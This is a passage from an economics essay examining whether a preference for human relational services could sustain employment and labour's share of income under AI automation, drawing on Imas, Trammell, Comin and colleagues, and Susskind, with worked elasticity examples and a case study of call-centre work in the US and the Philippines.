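Imas's historical evidence comes mainly from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020), which studies why workers move from farming to manufacturing and services as countries develop. One possible reason is prices. If factories become more productive and hairdressers don't, haircuts become relatively expensive, and people who keep buying them spend more of their money on them. Another is that people want different things as they get richer. The researchers estimated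 both effects using data from 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States. Among American households, they found that a 10% rise in total spending raises spending on services by 12% and spending on food at home by less than 4%.

Imas reports that income effects account for over 75% of past structural change. The figure in the paper he cites is over 73%, and it covers only the changes within countries that the paper's model predicts. The model accounts for only 57% of the variation in services employment relative to manufacturing, and part of that 57% comes from fixed differences between countries. An earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart found that prices and incomes mattered about equally. Income effects probably mattered most, but their exact share is uncertain.

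A bigger problem for Imas is that services in the American household data include housing, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. A family that gets richer, rents a larger flat and subscribes to more channels is spending more on services without paying for more human contact.

Spending also shifts towards services more slowly as countries get richer. For the Netherlands in 2000, the estimates imply that a 10% rise in total spending raises spending on services by only 10.4%. To sustain jobs in the long run, relational services would therefore have to grow much faster than services as a whole, and there is little data on whether they do.

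### How a mild preference could be enough

Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, has long been around 60%. In most economic models, it collapses if machines can do all the work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many such models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that fully automating production lowers labour's share. In a model by Restrepo (2025), it falls to zero.

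Philip Trammell, now head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, has since explained how a mild taste for human work could overturn this result. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell supposes that a person's wellbeing is

10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods they have and *L* the amount of human services. Machine goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human services only 1, so people could live well without any human services. But each extra machine good is worth less than the one before. Eventually, doubling their number cuts the value of another one by more than half, and because prices follow that value, total spending on machine goods falls. If *L* stays at 1, human services take 9% of spending when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

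This result depends on how readily people accept a machine's work instead of a person's, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and human services become 10% more expensive relative to machine goods, the quantity people buy falls about 5% relative to machine goods, so human services take a larger share of spending. If the elasticity is 2, the relative quantity falls about 17%, so the share shrinks.

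As an illustration, give human services a weight of 1% in people's preferences. Keep their quantity at 1, because the number of workers doesn't grow, and let machine output, *M*, rise from 1 to 99 to 9,801. If the elasticity is *σ*, then

spending on human services ÷ spending on machine goods = (1/99) × *M*^((1 − *σ*)/*σ*)

| Machine output | Human services' share of spending if the elasticity is 0.5 | Share if the elasticity is 2 |
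|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 99 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 9,801 | 99% | 0.01% |

With the same 1% weight, human workers receive nearly all the income in one case and almost none in the other. The example leaves out Imas's income effect, which would raise the human share in both columns if richer people favour human services.

Comin and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.26 among American households and 0.57 across countries, which would put us in the optimistic column. But their estimates are for food, manufactured goods and services, which can't easily replace one another. A customer can easily replace a bank's phone agent with software that settles the same dispute, so the elasticity between the two is probably well above 1. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study paid no clear premium for human-designed games, treating the two kinds of game as close substitutes.

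### Why Trammell expects labour's share to fall anyway

Trammell thinks a taste for human work will slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it. One reason is that human services take time to enjoy. Most people wouldn't watch a mediocre film even if it were free, because they have better things to do. As machines offer better ways to spend time, human services will have to compete with them. This is a serious problem for phone support, because a call with a pleasant representative might take ten minutes, while a customer's own AI assistant could settle the matter without taking any of the customer's time.

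People also keep inventing new things to buy, which can draw spending away from human service. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and tents they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, later generations bought cars and phones and spent almost nothing on singers. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because companies kept inventing other drinks. Advanced AI could invent new products faster than people ever did.

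Trammell adds that things other than human work will also stay scarce. Rich people could spend their money on natural beaches or on lawsuits against each other. They could also compete for status by owning the largest companies, which need not employ anyone.

Imas replies that machine-made goods displaced craftspeople when most households were poor and needed the cheapest option, and that tastes may change once everyone can afford the basics. Imas also points out that human services include far more than performances. Education, care, hospitality and similar fields employ nearly 50 million Americans. But many of these workers have jobs because no machine can yet look after a toddler or turn a patient in bed, so the number is weak evidence of a taste for human service.

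The closest thing to a historical test is Joachim Hubmer's research on American household spending, which both sides cite. Hubmer found that richer households spend more of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour, as Imas's argument requires. But labour's share of income fell as the country got richer, because firms kept finding new uses for machines. Economists dispute how much of that fall is real, and the blog Noahpinion discusses work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on how much of it reflects measurement. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas cited a paper that finds no fall at all if the accounting rules stay constant.

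### Is telephone support relational work?

Imas told Patel that work is relational if the service loses value when a machine replaces the person, and that this test applies to single tasks as well as whole jobs. If software did all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis, but patients would pay more to hear the diagnosis from a doctor, the job would still be relational. Imas would measure this by asking people what they'd pay for a service with and without a person doing one of the tasks, but no one has collected such data across occupations.

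Someone who calls about a disputed card charge loses nothing if software settles it correctly. A taste for human service could therefore sustain phone support jobs only if callers would pay for a person to listen to them.

The economist Daniel Susskind makes a similar point in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He asks what work would remain if machines did everything better than people, and one answer is "preference limits", tasks that people want a human to do. Some of these preferences are aesthetic, like the taste for a hand-tailored suit. Others concern achievement. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but people still watch humans play. Neither kind applies to a call about a phone bill, which leaves empathy as the reason to prefer a human agent.

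Susskind warns that professionals often overrate empathy because they confuse how they solve a problem with what the customer wants. Many shoppers, for example, turned out to want only to pay, and automated checkouts let them do that without a friendly cashier. Susskind also distinguishes understanding someone's feelings, which software can do well, from sharing them, which would require software that feels something. Only callers who want their feelings shared have a lasting reason to ask for a person. They might include someone who has lost their savings to a scam, or a widow closing her husband's account.

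Those calls could support some jobs, but probably not many. If they made up 5% of representatives' work in the United States, they would support about 130,000 of the 2.6 million jobs. The 5% is a guess, and some of those callers would rather talk to an AI than face a person.

Tastes can also change. Susskind doubts that people will insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the software becomes, and thinks they might even come to prefer a machine's work. In the month-long study described earlier, personal conversations with ChatGPT moved people in that direction. Imas suggests that evolution may work against this, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution takes many generations, and people who want a human spouse may not care whether a human serves them at the bank.

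### Would pay and jobs follow the spending?

Even if people spend more on human services, the number of jobs may not rise. In the illustration above, the quantity of human services never changes, so all the extra spending goes into higher pay for the same workers. In practice, people who lost other jobs would move into this work, which would raise employment but hold down pay. Many people could offer friendly company, so Autor and Thompson's argument in the previous section suggests it would pay poorly.

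The history of telephone operators is discouraging. American phone companies replaced them with automatic switching between about 1920 and 1940. Imas told Patel that the operators found other work at lower pay and that most were underemployed. Imas considers a slow decline like this one of the worst outcomes, because governments respond quickly to sudden mass unemployment but may ignore a gradual fall in pay.

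Workers could also do well even as their share of income falls. In the illustration's pessimistic column, human services shrink to 0.01% of spending, but the pay for one unit of human service buys 99 times as many machine goods as at the start. That would be a comfortable living for anyone whose main expense isn't land or something else that stays scarce.

The outlook is much worse for workers whose customers don't care whether they deal with a human. In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. An AI conversation cost $0.06 in Tannenbaum's sales trial, so a person who handled six chats an hour would earn an hourly wage of 36 cents. No one would accept that wage, so software would do all the work, unless computing power became scarce enough for its price to rise sharply.

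High pay for the remaining workers wouldn't prove that a taste for people was sustaining employment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which workers' total income can collapse while average pay in the surviving human jobs stays high or rises. If there were a tenth as many hotel concierges in 2040 and each earned twice as much as today, their total pay would have fallen by 80%.

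Trammell also warns that a few top entertainers could take most of the money people spend on human work. This is less likely in service, because a singer can perform to a stadium but a concierge can help only one guest at a time. Spending on human service would at least spread across many workers.

### Who would pay if incomes fall?

The second step of Imas's argument, in which cheaper goods make people richer, fails for anyone whose pay falls faster than prices. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $30,000 on things that AI can produce and $20,000 on human services. If AI halves the price of the things it can produce, the household can buy everything it bought before for $35,000 and has $15,000 left, some of which it might spend on more human services. But if AI also cuts the household's pay to $35,000, it has nothing left. If its pay falls further, the household will probably cut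 back on restaurants and personal trainers first, because these are luxuries.

The money the household loses doesn't disappear. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks who would buy the output if wages collapsed. Imas told Patel that the economy would shrink only if the owners of capital both stopped spending more and stopped investing, which is very unlikely. But growth that comes from building data centres doesn't help waiters.

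A mass market for human service needs many people with money to spend, because each customer has limited time. If 10,000 households each lose $15,000 and one owner gains the $150 million, the owner can't eat the 10,000 restaurant dinners those households would have bought with the money. The owner could hire a large personal staff, but many rich people prefer to invest most of their wealth.

Governments could help by taxing the gains from AI and sharing them. Imas and Trammell discussed options including a guaranteed minimum income and giving everyone shares in companies. Imas worries that people who live on a government payment would depend on whoever is in power. Shares would avoid part of that problem because people would own them.

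Governments could also buy human services themselves. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which automation lowers labour's share of income, but spending more of the economy's income on public services raises that share, because those services use more labour. Such spending would protect nurses and teachers but do little for call centres, since governments want to save money on their phone lines as much as banks do.

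Jobs that depend on rich customers could also change what work is like. Collier (2026), in *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, sees the relational sector as a return to life before industrialisation, when people's place in society depended more on their social connections than on their jobs. Collier expects people to get relational jobs through relationships and is uneasy about it. Call centres hire strangers after a short test, so if relational jobs replaced call centre jobs, people without connections would lose one of their easier ways into work.

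### Countries that sell routine service abroad

Imas says the argument works best for rich countries and may be "more worrying" for developing ones, because they earn their money by producing commodities for richer customers. The Philippines is an example. Fortune reports that its call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, but most of that work is routine service for foreign companies.

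If AI cut American phone companies' costs, their customers might spend the savings on restaurant meals or nursing care. That money would go to American waiters and nurses, while call-centre agents in the Philippines would lose work. The Philippines could earn some of the lost income back from tourists, or from Filipinos who work abroad and send money home, but a call-centre agent in Manila can't easily move into tourism or nursing.

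Because wages are low in the Philippines, a small taste for human service could sustain call-centre jobs there after similar jobs had disappeared in the United States. A Philippine agent who earns $1,000 a month for 160 hours of work costs $6.25 an hour before overheads. If a caller would pay $5 for human contact, that would cover 48 minutes of the agent's time, compared with about 14 minutes of an American representative's. However, the companies described earlier that advertised or charged extra for human service often promised agents in the customer's own country, so the callers most willing to pay may not want an agent abroad.

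Trammell told Patel that developing countries should start buying into the global economy now, for example through government funds that invest in the companies likely to gain from AI. With such a fund, the Philippines would still receive some of the profits if AI replaced its call-centre workers. Investing this way would be harder if a few private companies captured most of the gains, since outsiders can't easily buy shares in them. Trammell would also have countries keep investing in training, because AI may take longer to replace workers than expected.
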